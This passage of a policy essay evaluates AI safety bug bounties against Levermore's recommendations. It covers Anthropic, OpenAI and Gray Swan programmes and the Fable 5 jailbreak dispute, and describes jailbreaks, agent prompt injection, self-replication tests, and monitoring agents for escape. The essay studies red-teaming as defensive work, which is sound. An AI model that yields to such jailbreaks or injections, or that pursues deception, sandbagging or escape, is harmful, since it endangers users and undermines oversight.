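Levermore advises a lab that already has a bug bounty, as OpenAI did with Bugcrowd, to run its safety bounty on the same platform. Rice told him that HackerOne could run programmes with subjective criteria, and that a lab could change the scope as it learned. A platform can also help recruit participants and sort their reports. For Hack the Pentagon, HackerOne helped recruit 1,410 participants, who submitted 1,189 reports, and only 138 of those were valid and unique, according to the Department of Defense. Sorting reports like these normally takes hundreds of hours.

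Platforms now have far more experience with AI than they did in 2023. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) counts 1,121 programmes that included AI in their scope or received a valid report about it, up 270%. The report's AI safety category covers problems such as ethical misuse and unreliable output, so an evals bounty would still need its own experts to judge whether a capability is dangerous. These experts may also have more reports to read, since Wang and colleagues note that many poor AI-written reports greatly increased reviewers' workload in 2025.

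Levermore also advises offering more than money, such as leaderboards, feedback, community events, job opportunities and an explanation of why the work matters. He argued that HackerOne's surveys had repeatedly found learning to be a stronger motive than money, which was true when he wrote. In 2022, 79% of hunters said they hacked to learn and 72% for money, as Digitalisation World's *Hackers discover over 65,000 software flaws* reported. The order then reversed, with money leading by 80% to 78% in HackerOne's *2023 Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2023) and by 77% to 64% in its *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2024).

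The evidence supports some of his suggestions better than others. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023) reports a survey in which 159 hunters rated the benefits and frustrations of the work. Among the benefits, they rated money highest and learning second, with reputation and non-cash rewards such as merchandise last. This weakens the case for leaderboards. Feedback looks much more important, because the hunters' worst complaints were slow or missing replies, followed by unsatisfactory ones such as a lower reward than they had expected. An organiser would probably do better to spend staff time answering hunters promptly than building a ranking.

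Career benefits came in the middle of the list, but they may matter more in a safety bounty because the organiser is often hiring. An evals group could invite winners of its lower-tier prizes to apply for jobs, at almost no extra cost.

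## What to disclose and when to stop: the risks and caveats

Levermore thought trial bounties on the AI models of 2023 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe or make misuse much worse. He worried more about regular programmes on stronger models. In the Rethink Priorities report, he describes several ways a bounty could do harm and gives a reply to most, often from one of his interviewees.

### Findings that stay private

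People often post jailbreaks online (inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block). If a bounty pays them to report jailbreaks privately to the developer instead, the public may lose warning shots like the Sydney episode that Akash Wasil described. Levermore accepted that a programme with this effect could do more harm than good.

He replied that audits and red-teaming probably keep more findings private than bounties do. Auditors and red-teamers usually have a contract with the lab and know people there, while an open contest attracts many outsiders with no such ties. He also wanted judges to publish entries by default and publicly justify withholding any. OpenAI had done something similar in its GPT-4 technical report, publishing dangerous prompts and responses with some details removed.

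Publication by default is the stronger part of this reply. The comparison with audits doesn't help if the people who enter a bounty would otherwise have posted their findings. An organiser can also bind outsiders with a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic have done so, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

### Findings that do harm

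A hunter might repeat ARC Evals' self-replication test with a stronger model on the open internet instead of in a sandbox. The test might succeed, and the result might be irreversible. As a precaution, Levermore recommended that anyone offering a bounty for dangerous capabilities work with a team that develops evals. This helps with writing the rules, but hunters who use a public model work on their own computers, where nobody can make them use a sandbox. The organiser could at least refuse to pay for tests done outside one.

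Hjalmar Wijk was concerned that bounty hunters might share ways to misuse a model, such as getting it to run phishing scams, and that other people would then use them. Alex Rice replied that well-resourced people with bad intentions would probably find these methods anyway, so a bounty only makes it more likely that well-intentioned people find them first. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) makes the same argument about foreign adversaries.

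Rice's reply is plausible when applied to a foreign intelligence service, but weaker for people who can follow published instructions but could not have worked them out. Anthropic allows for this in the draft scale it published in 2026 for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A technique that is already public gets the top score for discoverability, and one that takes months of specialist work can score zero. Publishing a finding can therefore increase the risk even if a government could have found it alone, so Rice's reply supports letting hunters search more than it supports letting them publish.

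Anthropic's scale also suggests a way to check Rice's claim case by case, because it measures what a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have. One of its examples is a jailbroken model that finds the software flaw Log4Shell. This would have been serious in December 2021, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A bounty organiser could check whether other public models and tools already give the same help as the jailbreak.

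A good-faith discovery is also useful only if the developer can act on it. Fixing a model can be slow, so Levermore suggested that a lab might have to shut off access in the meantime. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes Google's disclosure policy as saying that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims can be true, since a developer may be able to block each method it learns about without ever blocking them all. But a developer can't patch copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so Rice's reply works best for jailbreaks of models that run only on the developer's own servers.

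Hunters might also use their new skills for crime. Rice said that people very rarely train in ethical hacking and then turn to crime, and that criminal groups already train their own hackers, so the world needs ethical hackers to oppose them. Levermore found this plausible and deferred to the experience of bug bounties, but he gives no figures, and Rice's company has an interest in the answer. Rice's argument carries over to AI fairly well, because it is about people's motives rather than how easily a company can fix its product. The size of the harm may not carry over, because a single exception would matter much more if the skill were getting a model to help make a pathogen.

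### Open, structured or closed disclosure

Levermore compares three ways to handle the results:

- **Open disclosure:** The organiser publishes everything. This raises awareness of the risks but gives attackers working examples.
- **Structured disclosure:** The organiser publishes results but leaves out dangerous details. This takes more work, and it gives labs a convenient excuse to withhold entries.
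- **Closed disclosure:** The organiser keeps everything confidential. This is the safest option against misuse, but safety researchers and the public learn nothing from the programme.

For the evals bounty and the lab contest, he recommends publishing every entry that the organiser judges safe. He wants organisers to announce this policy, with their reasons, before the contest starts. By the end, a lab knows which entries embarrass it and has an incentive to keep them private.

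An early announcement does little if the lab alone decides what is safe and can take as long as it likes. Levermore sets no deadline, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that hunters keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential and be allowed to describe their work in general terms once the lab has fixed the problem or an agreed period has passed. They would also let hunters inform governments and any other labs whose models have the same flaw.

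Telling other labs about a jailbreak matters because it may also work on their models. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers publish the reports or share them with competitors. They also built a tool that sends one report to many developers and coordinating bodies. They accept reports of all kinds of flaws, including safety problems that have not yet harmed anyone, following *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper that Longpre co-wrote.

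Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to create an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, alert every affected lab and set a date for publication. The proposal is modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for software since 1988. A central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so Longpre and colleagues' tool doesn't store reports.

How public a programme should be is still an open question. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that in September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute welcomed bounties for jailbreaks but listed this among the questions needing more research.

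### Safe harbour

AI companies' terms of service often forbid the testing that a safety bounty rewards, so bounty hunters risk losing their accounts or being sued. Levermore recommended that organisers publish a safe harbour policy, which is a developer's promise not to ban or sue people who test its systems in good faith. An independent organiser cannot make this promise for another company's model, and Levermore advised independent organisers to assess the legal risks themselves.

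The case for safe harbour grew after he wrote. In July 2023 leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for safe harbour. That June, Klyman and colleagues wrote for the Federation of American Scientists that few of the companies had kept their pledge. They asked Congress to extend a bill's proposed safe harbour for social media research to cover research on generative AI. They also wanted a Defense Department bounty for AI security flaws to cover "unsafe model behaviors". Several companies had indicated they would not change their policies until the government made them.

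*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) repeated the case for safe harbour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) later recommended protecting only researchers who follow published rules, disclose responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. Companies could promise this protection by contract without waiting for a law. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) released a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. CyberScoop reports that the safe harbour builds on a 2022 Justice Department decision to stop seeking charges against good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

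Many companies' safe-harbour promises may still not cover safety testing. Piao and colleagues found that 48 of 264 AI vendors have disclosure policies that mention AI flaws. Of those policies, 67% have a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of the policies that don't mention AI. But only three of the 11 vendors that mention jailbreaking accept reports of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that safe harbour may not clearly apply to jailbreaks that a policy excludes.

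No company can protect hunters from every law. Longpre and colleagues point out that even possessing evidence that a model produces child sexual abuse material may be a crime. Levermore suggested image generators as a possible target for bounties. Anyone who runs a bounty on them should exclude this material from its scope and tell hunters which authorities to contact if they come across it.

### Why AI is harder than software

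Another reason Levermore expected less from safety bounties than from bug bounties is that their success is harder to measure. A software company can count the flaws it has patched, but a lab that receives a thousand jailbreaks can't easily tell how much safer they have made its next model. Bounty hunters also get less feedback on whether their work was useful. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had warned in *Securing AI* (2022) that flaws in machine learning are often harder to identify precisely than software flaws, yet can be easy to exploit.

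The policies that Piao and colleagues collected fit his explanation. Vendors usually accept reports of flaws that threaten their own business. All nine that mention unauthorised access to data accept reports of it, and nine of the ten that mention model extraction (stealing a model) accept reports of that. They accept reports of jailbreaks much less often, and only one of seven vendors accepts reports of hallucinations (made-up facts). Vendors that exclude AI flaws often say that the flaws have no demonstrable impact or can't be reproduced reliably. Google says it rejects jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. That makes sense for a security team protecting customers from each other, but it doesn't cover the danger from users who are planning harm themselves.

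Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a lab may have a legal reason to ignore safety reports, because a written record of a known risk could later help someone sue it for negligence. This strengthens Levermore's case that labs may need outside funding or pressure to run these programmes.

### When to stop

Levermore advised starting with trials, which organisers can pause at the first sign of a dangerous result. If a programme continues, its organisers should review each year how far progress in AI has made public testing more dangerous and how much access they can still safely give bounty hunters. If the risk is too high, they should stop. He thought it possible but unlikely that AI would reach that point, depending on how well developers secured their systems. He also expected bounties to become less useful for finding talent as AI improved.

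The report doesn't name a capability, an incident or a level of risk that should end a programme, and it leaves organisers to judge their own work. A lab may also release a stronger model during the year between reviews, so it would be safer to repeat the review before adding each new model to the programme.

The US government's suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 illustrates the problem, although it did not involve a bounty. On 12 June 2026, days after the model's launch, the government barred foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not explain the concern in detail, but the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak. Anthropic had seen the technique used to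 find a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders called on the government to reverse the restrictions. The government lifted them on 30 June, and users regained access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This is mostly the company's account. Even so, the government and the developer had no shared standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model.

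Anthropic drafted its severity scale partly to give developers and governments such a standard. The scale has five levels, from zero to critical. The rating depends on how easily others could discover a jailbreak, what it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily someone could turn it into a working attack. Reviewers can raise the rating if no fix is likely soon. The scale covers single jailbreaks for cyberattacks and has no rule for ending a bounty, but an organiser could base one on it. For example, the programme might pause whenever hunters confirm a jailbreak in the top two levels that the lab cannot promptly fix.

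Stopping a bounty may achieve little if the model remains public, because people can still attack it but have less reason to report what they find. Levermore's stopping rule makes most sense for programmes that give hunters something they would not otherwise have, such as access to an unreleased model or a large prize for eliciting a dangerous capability. For other programmes, the lab may need to restrict the model itself.

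Levermore also considered whether even a trial was unwise, because other organisations might copy it and carry on after the risks had grown. He decided this was unlikely because bounties on AI models would rarely make money, so they would depend on labs and philanthropists, many of whom took catastrophic risk seriously. Bias bounties also hadn't spread beyond people who already cared about bias. His reasoning is less reassuring now that safety bounties have become better established, as he wrote in a later note.

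### The missing comparison

Levermore was fairly confident that some form of safety bounty would be beneficial and cheap to try, but he did not compare bounties in depth with audits, red-teaming, whistleblowing, better information security or hiring more safety researchers. This is a large gap, because he considered the organisers' lost time one of the two main downsides of a trial. Writing prize criteria, for example, could take an evals researcher away from testing models for a month.

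He still expected bounties to be a worthwhile part of a lab's testing. His evidence was that companies continue to pay for bug bounties, that browser bounties had compared well with hiring, and that one contact would run more bounties at AI labs if they had the capacity. None of this shows that spending $500,000 on an evals bounty would reduce risk more than spending it on audits. The report's only direct comparison comes from the unnamed researcher, who favoured red-teaming and audits over OpenAI's contest.

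Rice warned that too many organisations treat bounties as a complete solution, when they work better as one layer near the end of a security process. The two UK agencies likewise said that developers need good basic security first, and that handling the reports could take significant resources. A lab that already has audits and a red team could measure what a bounty would add by giving bounty hunters and a paid red team equal budgets to test the same model, then counting the serious flaws that only one group found.

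## Did later programmes follow the advice?

Several AI developers have run safety bounties since Levermore finished his report, and many of their choices match his advice, but that doesn't show that he influenced them. He drew much of his advice from interviews with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and HackerOne. All three companies later ran or hosted bounties, but the people he interviewed may not have needed his report to act on their own ideas. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, which announced a new bounty in August 2024, credits commitments that AI companies made through the White House and the G7, and doesn't mention Levermore. OpenAI's announcements of its bounties in 2025 and 2026 don't mention him either.

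### Anthropic's invited testers and its public demo

Anthropic already had an invite-only bounty on HackerOne for safety problems in its released models. The 2024 programme offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, said in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that bounties from AI developers had not focused on jailbreaks before and that many excluded them.

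*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme for which Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. About 183 of them became active. They tested an unreleased version of Claude protected by classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Participants tried to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if an automated grader found that it had at least half as much relevant detail as the answers of a model without safeguards. Anthropic told participants how the system was built, paid more for each extra question answered, and let most of them resubmit once after feedback.

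Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months and submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. (Anthropic usually quotes "over 3,000 hours", which is close to the bottom of the estimate's range of about 3,200 to 7,400.) Anthropic still paid $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes. That is about $520 per active participant, or $20 an hour.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it in that form, and its defence was less impressive than it sounds. The highest-scoring reports also mostly exploited the grading instead of defeating the safeguards, which is the usual danger of a precise win condition. However, one participant found a real flaw in how Anthropic had installed the classifiers, although the questions had not been designed to find it.

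In February 2025 Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days, but then four participants did. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. It had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and it added awards for the other two winners, which brought the total to $55,000.

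The prize money averaged $162 per participant and $15 an hour. Anthropic's 339 participants had all passed the first level, so more people probably tried. The four winners received an average of $13,750 each, close to the $12,000 or more per paid hunter in HackerOne's figures to 2020. These figures exclude staff time, computing and HackerOne's fees, and the hourly figure is low because almost all participants won nothing.

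Either of two differences, apart from who could take part, could explain why a week of open competition was more successful than two months with invited testers. The system in the public demo refused far fewer harmless requests than the prototype, and an automated grader told participants straight away whether an answer had passed.

Anthropic went back to invited testers for its next rounds. In May 2025, it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of another unreleased set of classifiers, then moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the top reward had reached $35,000 by June 2026 and that participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement.

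*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes tests of a later system that used eight questions and the same threshold of half the detail. Anthropic reports that testers found one high-risk flaw and no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. This is better evidence than the 2024 result because the final system refused only 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of real use.

### The dispute over Fable 5

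Anthropic ran another external bounty before it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. SecurityWeek reported that it lasted more than 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak. After the launch, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) said that people had bypassed the safeguards against cyberattacks, but the short post doesn't show what they obtained. Anthropic examined one researcher's examples. It said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public, according to SecurityWeek's Eduard Kovacs.

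Both sides could be right, because people call a model "jailbroken" whether they have got one forbidden answer from it or found a method that unlocks everything. The bounty was for a method that unlocks everything. Researchers at Amazon made the finding that led the US government to suspend the model, and by Anthropic's account it was the narrower kind. Anthropic later tested eight other models and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, had read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

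If an organiser pays only for universal jailbreaks, bounty hunters have little reason to report narrow ones, including those that might alarm a government. Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne programme for any potential jailbreak of Fable 5 that helps with cyberattacks, though it didn't mention payment in the announcement.

### OpenAI's two kinds of bounty

OpenAI keeps jailbreaks separate from other safety problems. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical threats, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI vetted the applicants, and its confidentiality agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

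A similar round for GPT-5.5 followed in 2026. That July, OpenAI (2026) turned it into a standing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The announcement doesn't say how many people took part in earlier rounds or whether anyone won.

In March, OpenAI (2026) launched the Safety Bug Bounty, which is open to the public and excludes jailbreaks. It mainly covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as browsing the web for a user. One target is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that hijacks someone else's agent. OpenAI pays for these attacks only if they work at least half the time. The forum post calls this far too strict, which is fair for attacks that are easy to repeat. An injection that works one time in ten and reaches a thousand people still has about a hundred victims. But the post treats the threshold as a general rule,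 whereas OpenAI's announcement states it only for prompt injection. The programme's rules also allow for less reliable exploits if the impact is high.

As Levermore advised, OpenAI runs this bounty on Bugcrowd, the same platform as its security bounty. Safety reports earn up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its usual rewards for security flaws and added bonuses. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the highest base reward stayed at $100,000, but bonuses can now take the total to $172,000. That total is about 23 times the maximum for safety reports.

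The gap is consistent with Levermore's expectation that companies would pay more readily for flaws that threaten their own business. The comparison is imperfect, since the $172,000 is for exceptional critical findings and OpenAI offers $50,000 for a biology jailbreak. Still, a skilled hunter choosing between OpenAI's two public programmes has an obvious reason to pick security.

Google's bounty for AI flaws resembles OpenAI's public one. According to the forum post, it pays up to $20,000 for problems such as an agent taking harmful actions or leaking a user's data, but nothing for jailbreaks.

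According to the post, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded six reports by June 2026, and the average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. If all six earned that average, OpenAI had paid out $1,500 in total.

The post dates the programme from July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it, possibly because the Bugcrowd listing began as a private programme. OpenAI's announcement calls the bounty launched in March "public" and mentions earlier private campaigns, but it doesn't confirm the July date. The start date affects the rate of rewards, since six in eleven months is about one every two months, while six in the three months since the public launch would be two a month.

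According to the post, the most likely explanation for so few rewards is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust. It also suggests that too few people know about the bounty, or that OpenAI defines valid reports narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts or why. Excluding jailbreaks probably also reduces the number of rewards, since people who already break chatbots for fun have little they can submit.

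### Contests run by outsiders

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for their developers, launched a public platform, the Arena, in September 2024. The Arena's contest in March and April 2025 is the largest of the independent tests of Levermore's idea described here. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and that more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. The prize fund was $171,800, or about $86 per participant and less than $3 per successful attack.

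The contest covered 22 models in 44 scenarios, such as getting a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Each scenario had its own success criteria. The agents used simulated tools, so attacks could not harm real patients or send emails to real people. Automated judges checked the entries, and experts from the UK institute could review appeals. Separate leaderboards rewarded speed, the number of successful attacks and being the first to break a model.

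Every model failed repeatedly, and participants elicited all the targeted behaviours. This makes it somewhat less likely that robustness explains OpenAI's few payouts, although the contest's models were a year older and the tools were not real. Gray Swan and the UK institute then selected 4,700 of the attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. Most models broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks on one model often worked on others, and larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to break. No lab could have learned this from a bounty on only its own model. The results also support Levermore's hope that many submissions together would be useful even if single ones were not.

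HackerOne ran a smaller contest with the training company Hack The Box in September 2025. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered but only 217 were active. About 98% of the active participants solved the introductory task and 34% the last one. Anthropic had a similar drop-off in 2024, when 45% of the people it invited became active. An organiser who budgets by sign-ups, as Levermore's $50 figure leads them to do, should expect more than half to drop out before serious testing starts.

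In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a $300,000 prompt injection contest, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. The best performer on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot, because the attacker may have to set up a website or plant images on a forum.

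Fredrikson said the Arena's community of about 15,000 had not shrunk, but only because Gray Swan worked to keep people interested. He thought an undergraduate without a technical background could still become competent fairly quickly. The relaunched Arena has permanent challenges for beginners, training certificates and a way for top performers to join real testing projects. His company sells access to these testers, and he did not say how many capable ones remain. Even so, his remarks fit Levermore's expectation that bounties would find less new talent as AI improved, and they suggest that an organiser now has to train people as well as attract them.

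### Scoring the programmes

The table compares five programmes with Levermore's main recommendations, going by what the organisers have announced or published.

| | Anthropic, invited (2024) | Anthropic, public demo (2025) | OpenAI, biology (2025–26) | OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty (2026) | Gray Swan, agents (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise criteria | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Independent organiser | No | No | No | No | Yes, with lab sponsors |
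| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $7,500 | $171,800 shared |
| Access beyond public models | Unreleased safeguards | Unreleased safeguards | No | No | Some unreleased models |
| Entries published | A few examples | General description | No | No | A few examples |
| Lessons shared | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Non-financial incentives | Feedback | Instant feedback, named winners | None announced | None announced | Leaderboards, instant feedback |
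| Annual risk review | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |

Organisers have followed the advice on precise criteria most closely. Except for OpenAI, they have also become better at sharing lessons. Levermore complained that few organisers of AI bounties had written up what they learned, and that his interviews about the Twitter and OpenAI contests had revealed surprises he could not have found by reading. Anthropic has since published even the error rate of its automated grader.

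No organisation in the table has announced the yearly review of whether public testing is still safe. Anthropic's bounties support its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the protections a more capable model must have before release, but the policy covers the safety of the model, not of the bounty. Gray Swan's precautions come closest to what Levermore wanted. Before a contest, Gray Swan tries to break out of its own test environments. It also monitors the agents for signs of escape and bans participants who ignore a misbehaving agent.

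Labs paying for jailbreaks have mostly settled on a combination of features that Levermore did not recommend together. The lab runs the programme itself, as in his lab contest. It sets fixed questions, which are precise like his evals bounty, and admits only vetted people under a confidentiality agreement, as in his vetted sprint. The prizes are modest for such a difficult task. OpenAI's biology programme and Anthropic's $35,000 round have all four features. Anthropic's 2024 and May 2025 rounds have at least the first three. Anthropic's public demo, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and Google's programme do not fit this design.

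This hybrid suits a lab that wants to know whether a particular safeguard works. The lab can compare results between versions, and few people see the dangerous answers. But fixed questions can only test for dangers the lab has already thought of, and confidentiality removes most of the warning shots that Levermore wanted. Vetting also makes it harder for unknown talent to join, although Anthropic admitted some motivated newcomers in 2024.

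Levermore was too pessimistic about labs giving bounty hunters more access than the public has. Anthropic has repeatedly let them test safeguards before release, although it has not let them retrain the model or examine its internal workings.

Levermore was more accurate about funding. One of his contacts had argued that labs already had enough reason to run bounties against misuse without outside money. Levermore agreed that the market would produce some work on misuse, though less than society needs, and even less on misalignment. Rethink Priorities gives no figures for this. The labs' jailbreak bounties all target misuse, mainly weapons and cyberattacks. His report also listed deception, power-seeking and sandbagging as behaviours a bounty could target, but none of these programmes makes any of them a main target.

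None of these programmes is a clear example of his first choice, an independent bounty for dangerous capabilities that professional evaluators have missed. Gray Swan's contests share its independence and precise criteria, but they pay people for making agents break rules, not for showing that a model can do something new and dangerous. In 2026 the forum post still proposed that organisations offer bounties for demonstrating risks such as a model copying itself in a controlled environment.
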